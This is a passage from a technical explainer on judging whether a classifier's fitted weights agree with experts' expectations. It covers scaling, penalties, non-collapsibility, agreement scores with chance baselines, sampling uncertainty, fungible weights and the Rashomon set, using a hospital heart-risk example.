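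Yes-or-no attributes fit this scale badly. When half the cases are "yes", the standard deviation is 0.5, so a change from no to yes spans two standard deviations. Gelman therefore proposes dividing numerical attributes by two standard deviations and leaving yes-or-no attributes unscaled. Age then has a weight of 1.36, diabetes 0.70 and LDL 0.64, which puts diabetes second. Gelman acknowledges that rare attributes remain awkward. With a 90/10 split, as for diabetes here, two standard deviations cover only 0.6 of the change from no to yes. Diabetes ranks high by how much it matters to a patient who has it, but lower by how much it helps to tell patients apart, because few have it.

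Other statisticians object to standardised weights altogether. The University of Virginia Library's *The Shortcomings of Standardized Regression Coefficients* simulates two populations in which one unit of an attribute adds 2.0 to the outcome. The attribute's standard deviation is 5 in one and 9 in the other, so the standardised weights are about 10 and 18, and the same relationship looks almost twice as strong in the second. In another simulation, a slope of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 9 looks stronger than a slope of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 4. The article also cites two real studies of cholesterol and heart disease, one of people aged 40 to 59 and the other mostly of people aged 60 to 75, so the spread of cholesterol probably differed between them.

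The same could happen at the hospital. If it had recruited only patients in their sixties, the standard deviation of age would be about 2.9 years instead of 11. Age would then score 0.18 in the last column, the same as smoking, even if its weight were still 0.62 per ten years. This objection rules out comparing standardised weights between populations. It matters less within one population, provided that the experts knew which population they were ranking for. Here they did, because the population was given on their sheet as adults aged 40 to 79.

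Correlated attributes also make the weights harder to interpret. Nathans, Oswald and Nimon (2012), in *Interpreting Multiple Linear Regression*, accept using standardised weights alone to measure importance when the attributes are uncorrelated. Otherwise, variance that several attributes share may be attributed to only one of them. They describe other measures, which can rank the same attributes differently. In the earlier example of two attributes correlated at 0.9, one received all the weight, although their slopes were nearly equal when each was used alone. An expert who ranks from experience would probably call the two almost equally important.

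### Categories, missing values and curves

When an attribute has several categories, the software turns it into yes-or-no columns, one for each category except a *reference category*, which the intercept covers. Suppose the hospital had recorded smoking as never, former or current. These three sets of weights are the same model:

| Reference category | Intercept | Never | Former | Current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
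| Never | −3.0 | (reference) | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| Former | −2.7 | −0.3 | (reference) | +0.4 |
| Current | −2.3 | −0.7 | −0.4 | (reference) |

A former smoker whose other attributes are zero scores −2.7 in every row, but the weight for former smokers is positive in the top row and negative in the bottom one. A cardiologist comparing former smokers with people who had never smoked might expect a positive weight, which would match the top row but not the bottom one. *Influence of Ethnicity, Gender and Answering Mode on a Virtual Point-to-Origin Task*, a study with several such attributes, fits its model with every combination of reference categories and notes that changing the reference only "phrases the result in a different way".

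Splitting attributes into columns also distorts scores that count attributes. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) uses data whose 12 attributes would become 106 columns, 15 of them for occupation. Readers think in terms of attributes, so a rank correlation over those columns would not measure the agreement they have in mind. The study concerns explanations of single predictions, but the same problem affects weights. One solution is to give each attribute a single figure, the standard deviation of its contribution across patients. If 50% of patients never smoked, 30% stopped and 20% still smoke, this figure is 0.27 for all three rows above. For an attribute with one column, it equals the size of the entry in the hospital's last column.

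Missing values can also produce arbitrary signs. Suppose some patients have no LDL measurement. The hospital fills the gap with the average, 3.5 mmol/l, and adds a yes-or-no attribute called "LDL missing", which gets a weight of −0.20. For a patient without a measurement, the two attributes together then add 0.32 × 3.5 − 0.20 = 0.92 to the score. If the hospital fills the gap with zero instead, "LDL missing" gets a weight of +0.92 and all the predictions stay the same. It is worse to leave out the extra attribute and code missing values as 99. Each missing value would then add about 32 to the score, and the fitting program could avoid absurd predictions only by pushing the LDL weight close to zero.

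An attribute's weight also depends on which other attributes are in the model. Hoaglin (2016), in *Regressions are commonly misinterpreted*, points out that 2x + 5t and −3x + 5(t + x) are always equal, although the weight of x is 2 in the first formula and −3 in the second. Similarly, if the hospital replaces LDL with total cholesterol, treated for simplicity as LDL plus HDL, the weight of HDL must change from −0.22 to −0.35 to keep the predictions the same. Hoaglin concludes that the names of the other attributes are part of the definition of a weight. He also rejects the usual phrase "with the others held constant", because the others are seldom constant in the data.

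The phrase doesn't apply when a model includes a curve, such as 0.12 × age − 0.0005 × age², because age can't change without its square changing too. The slope of this curve is 0.08 at age 40 and 0.04 at age 80. The weight on age, 0.12, is the slope at age zero. If age is measured from 60 instead, the curve stays the same but the weight becomes 0.06.

Centring the attributes can even change a weight's sign if the model includes an *interaction*, where the effect of one attribute depends on another. Gelman fits a linear regression to 989 American survey answers about party identification, on a scale from 1 (strong Democrat) to 7 (strong Republican). Income has a weight of −0.43, and income times ideology has a weight of 0.15. After Gelman centres and rescales the attributes, income has a weight of +0.41, although the model fits exactly as well as before. The −0.43 is the income slope for someone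 with an ideology of zero, but the ideology scale starts at 1 (very liberal). In the original units, the income slope is −0.28 for the most liberal people and +0.62 for the most conservative.

If a feature's effect differs between groups and the model omits that interaction, its single weight will usually fall between the groups' effects, at a point that depends on who is in the data. Suppose smoking adds 0.9 to the score of patients under 60 and 0.2 to the score of older patients. The hospital's weight of 0.45 would then be about right for a mixed group, and the cardiologists' range of 0.5 to 1.0 might be correct for the middle-aged smokers they had in mind. Fitting the model separately to the two age groups would show whether this explains the disagreement.

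Unlike relabelling, cutting a numerical attribute into bands discards information. One three-band scheme in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* treats everyone aged 44 to 90 as 67. Banding can also change how important an attribute appears. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) examines an income classifier using SHAP, a method of dividing one prediction among the attributes. Putting age into 12 bands cut its share of one person's prediction from 0.99 to 0.37 and moved it from first to fifth in importance, although the classifier was unchanged.

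### How penalties shrink rare attributes

Units matter even more with regularisation, because they then affect the predictions as well as the weights. *Ridge* regression penalises the squares of the weights, and the *lasso* penalises their absolute sizes and sets some of them to exactly zero. A weight of 0.0083 per mg/dl adds almost nothing to either penalty, while the equivalent 0.32 per mmol/l adds more and shrinks more. The choice of reference category also affects the predictions. The squared weights in the three rows of the smoking table add up to 0.58, 0.25 and 0.65, so ridge regression would treat the rows differently although they describe the same model.

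Most analysts rescale the attributes before applying a penalty, but there are several ways to do it. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, work out the consequences for yes-or-no attributes in linear regression. Let q be the share of cases with "yes", so that the attribute's variance is v = q(1 − q). Let n be the number of cases, λ the strength of the penalty and s the number by which the analyst divides the attribute. If the attributes are uncorrelated and the data contain no noise, a positive true weight w becomes

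ridge: w × nv / (nv + λs²)

lasso: w − λs / (nv), or zero if that is negative

The table shows the results of these formulas for a true weight of 1 and 1,000 cases, with λ = 100 for ridge and λ = 50 for the lasso.

| Share of "yes" | Ridge, no scaling | Ridge, divided by standard deviation | Lasso, no scaling | Lasso, divided by standard deviation | Lasso, divided by variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
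| 50% | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

Without scaling, both the ridge and lasso penalties nearly or completely remove a rare attribute, even though it matters as much as the others to a person who has it. Dividing each attribute by its standard deviation, the usual practice, solves the problem for ridge but only reduces it for the lasso. Larsson and Wallin recommend dividing by the variance for the lasso, though this makes the estimates less stable. No scaling works for the elastic net, which combines the two penalties. Real attributes are almost always correlated, but Larsson and Wallin found the same pattern in experiments with a much wider range of data.

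They also fitted the lasso to four real datasets twice, once after dividing each attribute by its standard deviation and once after dividing it by its largest absolute value. In one dataset, the five largest weights under the first method were all zero under the second. In another, a weight fell from 1.8 to 0. None of the 20 weights they list switched between positive and negative.

For a fair comparison, the analyst should therefore compare an expert's range with an unpenalised weight, which the hospital can get by refitting the model on the same attributes without a penalty. But the refitted model is a different classifier, so if the hospital uses the penalised one, the refitted weights are evidence about patients and don't describe how the hospital's classifier calculates risk. The analyst should also decide beforehand how to score a weight of exactly zero where the experts expected a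 positive or negative one. It is better to count these zeros separately than as matches or mismatches.

### Why a weight grows when an unrelated predictor joins the model

Adding an attribute to a logistic model can also change the weight of an attribute it is uncorrelated with, which would not happen in a linear regression. Williams (2012) demonstrates this with 500 simulated cases and two attributes whose correlation is exactly zero. One attribute has a weight of 0.739 in a model of its own and 1.789 when the other is added.

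*Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually-randomised trials* (Morris, Walker and colleagues, 2021) describes an imaginary trial of a harmful treatment that is small enough to check by hand. Of its 40 patients, 20 have a poor outlook and 20 have a good one. Each group splits evenly between treatment and control, so treatment is unrelated to outlook.

| Patients | Deaths, control | Deaths, treated | Odds ratio | Weight (its logarithm) |
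|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor outlook | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 | 2.20 |
| Good outlook | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 9 | 2.20 |
| Everyone | 6 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 5.4 | 1.69 |

A logistic regression on treatment alone gives treatment a weight of 1.69. Adding outlook as a second attribute raises that weight to 2.20, even though there is no confounding. The treatment multiplies the odds by 9 in both outlook groups.

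The difference arises because the log-odds of an average risk generally differ from the average of the individual log-odds. The treated patients' risks are 0.9 and 0.5, with log-odds of 2.20 and 0, which average 1.10. Their average risk is 0.7, which has log-odds of only 0.85. The controls' log-odds average −1.10, but their average risk of 0.3 corresponds to −0.85. Mixing patients with different outlooks therefore moves both groups' log-odds closer to zero and narrows the gap between them. Statisticians call this *non-collapsibility*.

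Williams explains this using a hidden continuous quantity, where the outcome occurs if the quantity exceeds a threshold. Logistic regression fixes the quantity's unexplained variance at π²/3, or about 3.29. In linear regression, the unexplained variance shrinks when a new attribute explains some of it, as *Comparison of logistic-regression based methods for simple mediation analysis* also points out. In logistic regression it can't shrink, so the scale of the hidden quantity expands and the weights grow with it. In Williams's simulation, the standard deviation of the hidden quantity rose from 2.34 to 5.34. Dividing the weights by these standard deviations gives nearly equal values, 0.316 and 0.335.

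This matters for experts who take their expectations from published odds ratios. Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020), in *Making apples from oranges*, construct a case in which the odds ratio is 10 among people alike in one strong predictor and about 1.6 in the whole population. They stress that each set of attributes adjusted for has its own odds ratio. The overall odds ratio also depends on the mix of people. If Morris and colleagues' trial had three times as many patients with a poor outlook, the overall odds ratio would be 6 instead of 5.4, while the ratio within each group would still be 9.

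Published odds ratios are often adjusted for different sets of attributes. Reinhammar and Waernbaum (2025), in *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, reviewed 66 articles on risk factors from major medical journals and their sister journals. Of the 58 that set out to explain a disease, 32 used logistic regression, and all 32 reported odds ratios. They warn that two studies can each adjust for an adequate set of attributes and still give odds ratios that are not comparable.

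Non-collapsibility often has little practical effect. Pearce (2026), in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, describes an imaginary group of 40,000 people, of whom 22.5% develop a disease. The odds ratio for exposure is 2.43 ignoring sex and 2.50 after adjusting for it, giving weights of 0.89 and 0.92. Pearce considers the problem trivial for rare diseases, although risks can be high in some subgroups even when they are low overall. Williams tried real data and also found no serious distortion. In a reanalysis of a study of students' expectations about work, adding other attributes to the model appeared to shrink the weight for race by 0.024, or by 0.089 after correcting for the change of scale. If few of the hospital's patients have heart attacks, non-collapsibility is unlikely to explain much of a gap on the sheet. It would be a more likely explanation in the Whickham survey, in which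 28% of all the women and about 86% of the oldest had died.

Pearce points out another problem with *case-control studies*, which compare people who have a disease with a sample of others. The quantity their odds ratio estimates depends on how the researchers chose the others. In Pearce's example, sampling from people who never got the disease gives an odds ratio of 2.43, while sampling from everyone present at the start gives 2.00, which is the ratio of the risks. The logarithms are 0.89 and 0.69, a bigger gap than the one from adjusting for sex.

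Where the difference matters, the analyst can convert the classifier's weight before comparing it with the published figure. Daniel and colleagues describe how to do this, as do Reinhammar and Waernbaum. The analyst sets the attribute to "yes" for every patient and averages the predicted probabilities, does the same for "no", then converts both averages to odds and divides the first by the second. In Morris and colleagues' trial, the averages are 0.7 and 0.3, which gives the correct ratio of 5.4. If the published figure adjusts for age, the analyst can average within each age instead.

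Signs can be compared without conversion. When an attribute multiplies the odds by the same factor in every group and there is no confounding, non-collapsibility pulls the weight towards zero without changing its sign. So a published odds ratio above 1 supports expecting a positive weight, even if it is a poor guide to the weight's size.

### Four measures of agreement

Researchers who compare explanations of machine learning models have ready-made formulas for agreement. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) proposes six, which also work for comparing a model's weights with a sheet of expectations. Three of the four measures below are among them or adapt them, and the fourth uses the experts' ranges. For m attributes:

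sign agreement = (number of weights with the expected sign) / m

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σ dⱼ² / (m(m² − 1)), where dⱼ is the difference between the expert's rank and the model's rank for attribute j

top-k overlap = (number of attributes in both the expert's top k and the model's top k) / k

range agreement = (number of weights inside the expert's range) / m

The next table applies them to the hospital's weights.

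| Attribute | Expected sign | Sign matches | Experts' rank | Model's rank | Inside range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | + | Yes | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Systolic blood pressure | + | Yes | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| Smoking | + | Yes | 3 | 6 | No |
| LDL cholesterol | + | Yes | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| HDL cholesterol | − | Yes | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| Diabetes | + | Yes | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| Parent with early heart disease | + | Yes | 7 | 7 | Yes |
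| Regular exercise | − | No | 8 | 8 | No |

Sign agreement is 7/8, or 0.88. The squared rank differences add up to 16, so the rank correlation is 1 − 96/504 = 0.81. The experts' top three are age, blood pressure and smoking, and the model's are age, LDL and blood pressure, so the overlap is 2/3. Range agreement is 6/8, or 0.75.

Sign agreement ignores the size of the weights. The hospital's weight for exercise is so small that it hardly affects any prediction, yet its wrong sign counts as much as a wrong sign for age would. The measure also counts all expectations equally, although all five cardiologists agreed about age and only three expected a negative weight for exercise.

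Rank correlation covers the whole list but ignores the signs, since the cardiologists ranked by size alone. Exercise counts as a perfect match because it is last in both columns, even though its weight has the wrong sign. Rank correlation also ignores how close the weights are. Those for HDL and diabetes have sizes of 0.22 and 0.21 per standard deviation, so a tiny change in the data could swap their ranks. The result also depends on the scale, and would fall from 0.81 to 0.69 on Gelman's, where diabetes comes second.

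Top-k overlap suits long lists, because experts are unlikely to have an opinion about, say, the 400th attribute. But it changes abruptly at the cut-off and ignores order and signs within the top k. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* has stricter versions that also require the same sign, the same rank or both, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) uses the same set. Requiring the same rank leaves only age as a match in the hospital's top three, so the score drops to 1/3. *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (2023) omits this strict rank measure and uses rank correlation, because rank correlation covers all the attributes. Another of the six measures is the share of pairs that both lists put in the same order, which is 24 of 28 here.

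Range agreement is the strictest measure but also the easiest to inflate, because an expert who gives every weight a range of −5 to 5 will never be wrong. The average width of the ranges should therefore appear beside the score. Near misses also count the same as large ones. The smoking weight missed its range by only 0.05, which a penalty, an omitted interaction or chance could easily explain.

### What chance alone would give

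Suppose seven of eight weights have the sign the experts expected. If each sign were a fair coin toss, there would be 256 equally likely results. One of them has eight matches and eight have seven, so the probability of seven or more matches would be 9/256, or about 0.035. This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the agreement would count as statistically significant.

But we shouldn't expect half the weights to be negative, because the hospital chose most of its attributes for raising the risk of a heart attack. Most of the experts' signs and most of the model's weights are positive. A model with eight positive weights would match six of the cardiologists' signs even if it were no good otherwise.

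A fairer baseline keeps the model's seven plus signs and one minus sign but shuffles them randomly among the eight attributes. Seven signs match if the minus lands on HDL or exercise, where the cardiologists expect a minus, and five match otherwise. The average is 5.5 matches, and the probability of seven or more is 2/8, or 0.25. The hospital's result is therefore weak evidence that the model has put the right signs on the right attributes.

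The chance baseline must therefore account for how many signs are positive. This also applies to Zou and Liu's test with randomly drawn weights, in which a language model matched five of six signs.

The result of shuffling depends on how the analyst codes the attributes, which is a good reason to settle the coding when the experts fill in the sheet. If the hospital had recorded "low HDL" and "no regular exercise", the cardiologists would have expected eight plus signs. The model would still have seven pluses and one minus, so every possible shuffle would give seven matches, while the coin-toss figure would still be 0.035. When every expected sign is a plus, the signs can't show whether a model distinguishes one attribute from another.

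Eight attributes with two expected minus signs can't show much either. If the model had matched all eight signs, the probability of a random shuffle doing the same would have been 1/28, or 0.036. With four expected minus signs, it would have been 1/70, or 0.014. Leaving out the two attributes on which the cardiologists disagreed doesn't help. The model matches all six remaining signs, but one shuffle in six would also put its only minus sign on HDL.

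The other measures also need baselines. Two random lists of three attributes out of eight share at least two with a probability of 16/56, or 0.29, so the hospital's top-three overlap is no stronger evidence than its sign agreement. A rank correlation of 0.81 or more occurs in only about 1% of random orderings. For the ranges, one can shuffle the eight fitted weights among the attributes and count how many fall inside. On average 2.75 do, compared with six of the actual weights, though this baseline is rough because the weights have different units. Most of the evidence for agreement on this sheet comes from the sizes of the weights, even though signs are easier for experts to predict. The four scores shouldn't count as four separate confirmations, because they all come from the same eight weights.

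### Judging a text classifier word by word

A text classifier may have thousands of weights, one for every word in its vocabulary, and no expert will write down an expectation for each. One alternative is to ask people whether the largest weights make sense. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, did this for logistic regressions on four collections of short texts. Two of the classifiers separated positive from negative reviews, and two detected abusive comments.

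Wang and Culotta kept the words whose weights exceeded 1.0 in three of the collections and 0.7 in the fourth. Two people labelled some of these words as genuine or spurious. A word was genuine if one would expect it, all else being equal, to help determine the right label for a sentence. In film reviews, "masterpiece" was genuine, while "Spielberg" was spurious because the director's films tend to get good reviews but his name itself isn't praise.

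| Texts | Genuine words | Spurious words | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 174 | 90 | 66% |
| Kindle reviews | 100 | 119 | 46% |
| Wikipedia comments | 73 | 40 | 65% |
| Tweets | 45 | 72 | 38% |

The two people gave the same label to about 96% of the words. Random labelling in the same overall proportions would give agreement on only about half, so people could judge the words consistently. Most of their differences concerned slang and abbreviations. They rejected 321 of the 713 words. Some words with large weights were not sensible. For example, "Seagal", the name of an actor known for martial-arts films, had a larger negative weight than "failure".

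Wang and Culotta also tried a general dictionary of positive and negative words in place of human labels. The dictionary missed words that matter only in one setting, such as "typo", which is a complaint in a Kindle review. It also couldn't account for words like "joke", which is positive in "funny jokes" but negative in "this movie is a joke". A published list of expected signs has the same weakness as a published odds ratio, since both come from a different setting.

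The labels depend on what words mean, so a word can be labeled spurious even when its weight correctly describes the data. For example, reviews that mention Spielberg were more often positive. Wang and Culotta removed spurious words from the classifier and measured the change in performance. On sentences where those words had pointed to the wrong class, such as a negative review that mentions Spielberg, performance improved by up to 20 percentage points for film reviews and 30 for Kindle reviews. It fell by about 20 points on sentences where the words had pointed to the right class. These sentences were more common, so overall performance gradually declined as Wang and Culotta removed more spurious words.

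## How firmly the data fix the weights, and what agreement then proves

Agreement scores treat each fitted weight as exact. Another sample of patients from the same hospital would produce somewhat different weights, and even within one sample, other weightings usually predict almost as well as the best. If many of these alternative weights would contradict the experts, the observed agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

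### Standard errors and refitting

The *standard error* of a weight is the standard deviation of that weight across many samples of the same size. In about 95% of samples, the interval extending 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimated weight contains the true weight, which is the weight that the same method would give on the whole population.

With a single yes-or-no attribute, the weight's standard error is the square root of the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts. For smoking in the Whickham survey, this is √(1/139 + 1/443 + 1/230 + 1/502) = 0.126, so the interval around the weight of −0.379 runs from −0.63 to −0.13. Adding age band to the model makes the smoking weight positive and raises its standard error to about 0.17.

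For several attributes in a logistic regression, a rough formula is

standard error of wⱼ ≈ 1 / (sⱼ × √(n × p(1 − p) × (1 − Rⱼ²)))

where sⱼ is the attribute's standard deviation, n is the number of cases, p is the share with the outcome, and Rⱼ² is the share of the attribute's variance that the other attributes can predict. The formula is only good when the cases' risks don't differ greatly.

Suppose the hospital had 4,000 patients, 320 of whom had heart attacks, and the attributes were nearly uncorrelated. The smoking weight of 0.45 then has a standard error of 0.15 and an interval from 0.16 to 0.74, which overlaps the cardiologists' range of 0.5 to 1.0. The interval for exercise runs from −0.13 to 0.33, so its wrong sign could easily be chance. The interval for a parent with early heart disease runs from −0.04 to 0.54, so its sign, one of the seven that match, could also be chance. The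 data therefore determine only six of the eight signs, and the other two belong to the attributes on which the cardiologists disagreed.

Correlation between attributes makes this worse. If exercise were correlated at 0.9 with one other attribute, the standard error of its weight would be 2.3 times as large, and at 0.98 it would be five times as large.

Analysts can also estimate the spread with the *bootstrap*. They draw 4,000 patients at random from the original 4,000, allowing repeats, refit the model, and do this perhaps a thousand times. The weight on exercise would have the expected negative sign in about 20% of the refits. They can also recalculate the agreement scores for each refit and report a spread beside the single figure of 0.88. Each refit has to repeat every step that used the data, including the choice of penalty and the selection of attributes.

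### Which attributes survive selection

Selection matters because the usual standard error formula assumes that the analyst chose the attributes before seeing the outcomes. Suppose an attribute has a true weight of 0.1 and a standard error of 0.1, and the analyst keeps it only if its estimated weight is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The analyst will keep it in about 17% of samples. In those samples, the estimate averages about 0.25, and the nominal 95% confidence interval contains the true weight only 84% of the time.

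The problem is worse for an attribute with a true weight of zero. It is selected in 5% of samples, and its interval then never contains the true weight, because an attribute is selected only if its interval excludes zero. An analyst who starts with 100 useless attributes will keep about five, each apparently well supported. The enema study selected its attributes by significance, so its weight of 0.89 for a palpable lump is probably too large. One remedy is to select attributes on half the cases and estimate their weights on the other half, though this makes the intervals wider.

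The lasso selects attributes by setting some weights to zero, and its selection can change a great deal from sample to sample. Mullainathan and Spiess (2017) used it to predict the logarithm of house values from 150 attributes of 51,808 owner-occupied American homes. They divided the homes at random into ten parts of about 5,000 and fitted a lasso to each, using the same penalty so that only the sample varied. Each fit dropped more than half the attributes, but few attributes were consistently kept or consistently dropped. All ten fits were about equally accurate.

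Mullainathan and Spiess attribute this to correlated attributes, such as the number of rooms and the floor area, which can stand in for each other. An ordinary regression would give the weights of such attributes large standard errors, which show the reader that the weights are uncertain. The lasso produces a definite list of attributes without showing that uncertainty. Their main lasso gave the number of dining rooms a weight of zero, but that is no reason for an estate agent who thinks dining rooms matter to change their mind.

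A tutorial, *Introduction to Machine Learning*, adds 20 columns of random numbers to 43 real attributes from the same housing survey. The lasso with the best estimated accuracy gives nonzero weights to 49 of the 63 columns, so at least six of those 49 are random. As the tutorial strengthens the penalty, the weight on bathrooms jumps up at the points where bedrooms and dining rooms drop out of the model, because bathrooms then supply part of what those attributes contributed to the prediction.

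A common response is *stability selection*, in which the analyst runs the lasso on many subsamples and keeps the attributes it selects often. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, prove that this can backfire when several attributes are close proxies for one important unmeasured quantity. The lasso typically selects one proxy, and which one varies between subsamples. If three proxies each appear in a third of the subsamples and the analyst requires 60%, stability selection drops all three, and the resulting model predicts worse than the plain lasso. Faletto and Bien's method uses the analyst's knowledge of which attributes belong together. Experts can often judge this more reliably than they can judge which of three near-duplicates should get the weight.

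### Logistic weights with many attributes

Standard errors also assume that the cases far outnumber the attributes, and textbooks often advise five or ten cases per attribute. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, show that this is too few. They simulated unpenalised logistic regressions with five cases per attribute (4,000 cases and 800 independent attributes), and the fitted weights were about 1.5 times too large. With ten cases per attribute the factor was still 1.17, and it stayed there when they quadrupled both the cases and the attributes. The excess disappears only as the number of cases per attribute grows, and it is larger when the attributes predict the outcome strongly.

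Weights that are too large make the predictions too confident. A patient with a true score of 2 has a probability of 0.88, but weights 1.5 times too large raise the score to 3 and the probability to 0.95. The usual standard errors are also too small. In one of the simulations, the weights of irrelevant attributes had a standard deviation of 4.75, but the standard formula gives 2.66. A significance test at the 5% level flagged 10.8% of these attributes, and a test at the 0.01% level flagged nearly 14 times as many as it should have.

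The inflation factor is the same for every attribute. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (Zhao, Sur and Candès, 2020) proved that this holds even when the attributes are correlated. Inflation alone therefore doesn't change the weights' signs or ranks, but it can push weights outside an expert's range. The extra spread can change signs. With five cases per attribute, the estimate of a true weight of 3 on the simulation's scale would average 4.5 with a standard deviation of about 4.7, so it would be negative in about 17% of samples.

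Sur and Candès also describe a way to estimate the factor from the data. The analyst takes smaller and smaller subsamples until some weighting separates the two classes perfectly. The size at which this happens indicates how strongly the attributes predict the class, and the analyst calculates the factor from that. Once perfect separation is possible, there are no best weights, because larger ones always fit better. A text classifier with more words than texts therefore needs a penalty that shrinks its weights, so the factor of 1.5 doesn't apply. For the hospital, with 500 patients per attribute, the inflation is negligible.

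### What a different weighting costs

Sampling error shrinks as cases accumulate, but some looseness in the weights remains however many cases there are. Linear regression shows it most clearly. Let every attribute and the outcome have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let *R-squared* be the share of the outcome's variance that the predictions account for. Now change the least-squares weights by amounts d₁ to dₘ. Each case's error changes by d₁x₁ + … + dₘxₘ. Least-squares errors are uncorrelated with every attribute, so the variance of this change simply adds to the variance of the errors:

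loss of R-squared = variance of (d₁x₁ + … + dₘxₘ) = d′Rd

Here R is the table of correlations between the attributes. For two attributes with correlation r, the loss is d₁² + d₂² + 2r·d₁d₂. If the analyst moves an amount t from one weight to the other, the loss is only 2t²(1 − r).

Suppose both weights are 0.3 and the analyst will accept a loss of 0.005.

| Correlation | Best R-squared | Amount that can move | Resulting weights |
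|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.180 | 0.050 | 0.350 and 0.250 |
| 0.9 | 0.342 | 0.158 | 0.458 and 0.142 |
| 0.98 | 0.356 | 0.354 | 0.654 and −0.054 |

When two features have a correlation of 0.9, their weights can go from equal to one being three times the other with little loss of accuracy. At 0.98, one of the weights can even change sign. Two experts who disagree about whether that weight should be positive or negative could therefore each have a model that matches their expectation, and the two models would predict almost equally well.

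The data fix the sum of the two weights much more firmly. Moving both weights in the same direction by t worsens the fit by 2t²(1 + r), so at a correlation of 0.9, each can move by only 0.036 before the fit worsens by 0.005. This keeps the sum between about 0.53 and 0.67, but the data barely constrain how it is split between the two weights. When attributes are highly correlated, it is therefore better to ask experts about them together, for instance whether people who are high on both have a higher risk.

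One might object that there is no reason to consider weights that fit worse than the best ones. With 1,000 cases and a correlation of 0.98, the standard error of each weight is about 0.13, so the confidence interval already excludes zero. With 100,000 cases, the interval would be ten times narrower.

One reason is that the best-fitting weights are often not the ones the expert has in mind. Suppose four attributes all correlate at 0.5 with each other and with the outcome. A regression on all four gives each a weight of 0.20. If the hospital never recorded one of them, a regression on the other three gives each a weight of 0.25, with an R-squared of 0.375. An expert who is thinking of all four and expects 0.20 is right about the four-attribute model, but using 0.20 in the three-attribute model lowers the R-squared to 0.36. Collecting more cases would not remove this difference.

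Another reason is that people rarely measure accuracy finely enough to notice small losses. Mullainathan and Spiess tested their lasso on 41,808 homes, and its R-squared of 43.3% still had a standard error of roughly two percentage points, about four times the 0.005 in the table. Comparing two models on the same homes is more precise, but few organisations would reject a model for a loss of half a percentage point.

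### Fungible weights and the Rashomon set

With three or more attributes, any set of weights other than the best one belongs to an infinite family with exactly the same R-squared. Waller (2008), in *Fungible weights in multiple regression*, calls the members of such a family *fungible* because they are interchangeable in terms of fit.

A worked example on the statistics website of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) predicts 200 pupils' writing marks from their marks in reading, mathematics and science. The best standardised weights give an R-squared of 0.467. The program then generates 200 other sets of weights, all with an R-squared of 0.462. The table shows the best weights and, for each subject, the alternative that gives it the most weight.

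| Weighting | Reading | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit | 0.255 | 0.316 | 0.211 |
| Highest weight for reading | 0.350 | 0.257 | 0.166 |
| Highest weight for mathematics | 0.197 | 0.408 | 0.163 |
| Highest weight for science | 0.208 | 0.267 | 0.303 |

Any of the three subjects can have the largest weight if the fit is allowed to fall by 0.005. A teacher who ranked mathematics first would agree with the best-fitting model, but this would be little evidence for that ranking, because science has the largest weight in a model that fits nearly as well. The signs are much firmer, because all three weights are positive in all 200 weightings. With so few pupils, sampling error is a bigger problem than fungibility. The 95% interval for the reading weight runs from about 0.11 to 0.40, while its fungible weights run from 0.15 to 0.35. With 20,000 pupils, the sampling interval would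 be about a tenth as wide, but the fungible range would stay the same.

Waller and Jones (2009), in *Locating the extrema of fungible regression weights*, show how to find the members of a family that most and least resemble the best weights, which saves searching through hundreds. Jones (2013), in *Fungible weights in logistic regression*, extends the idea to classifiers. There the fit is measured by the *log-likelihood*, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to what actually happened. For small changes the loss is approximately

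½ × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) × (d₁xᵢ₁ + … + dₘxᵢₘ)²

summed over the cases, where pᵢ is the predicted probability for case i. The formula resembles d′Rd, except that cases with probabilities near 0 or 1 count for little. In simulations from 64 populations, Jones found that the strength of the attributes as predictors determined the size of the fungible weights, and that their correlations helped to determine which combinations of weights could move. The number of attributes made no appreciable difference. The software documented by Jones and Waller, in *fungibleL*, reports the lowest and highest fungible value of each weight in a logistic regression.

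Machine learning researchers call this freedom the *Rashomon effect*, a name the statistician Leo Breiman took from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The *Rashomon set* contains all models of a given kind that predict almost as well as the best one. Rudin recounts that Bruce Hoadley encountered the effect while designing credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), where models with 27 to 36 attributes did equally well on test data.

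For least squares, the Rashomon set is every weighting whose loss d′Rd is at most some tolerance ε. Each weight can then range over

wⱼ ± √(ε / (1 − Rⱼ²))

With the two weights of 0.3, a tolerance of 0.005 and a correlation of 0.9, each weight can range from 0.14 to 0.46, so every good model gives both attributes a positive weight. At a correlation of 0.98, the range is −0.06 to 0.66. This includes zero, so a good model can omit either attribute, but not both, because removing both reduces R-squared from 0.356 to zero. Readers can therefore easily mistake a list of individually dispensable attributes for a list of unimportant ones.

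The Rashomon Importance Distribution, a measure from Rudin's group, covers both kinds of uncertainty. It takes many bootstrap samples, finds the good models for each, and records how important each attribute is in all of them, which gives a distribution for each attribute instead of a single figure. An expert's expectation that holds across nearly the whole distribution has passed a much harder test than one that holds in a single fitted model. But the analyst still chooses the tolerance for counting a model as good, and a generous tolerance can make almost any weight look undetermined.

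### Equal weights

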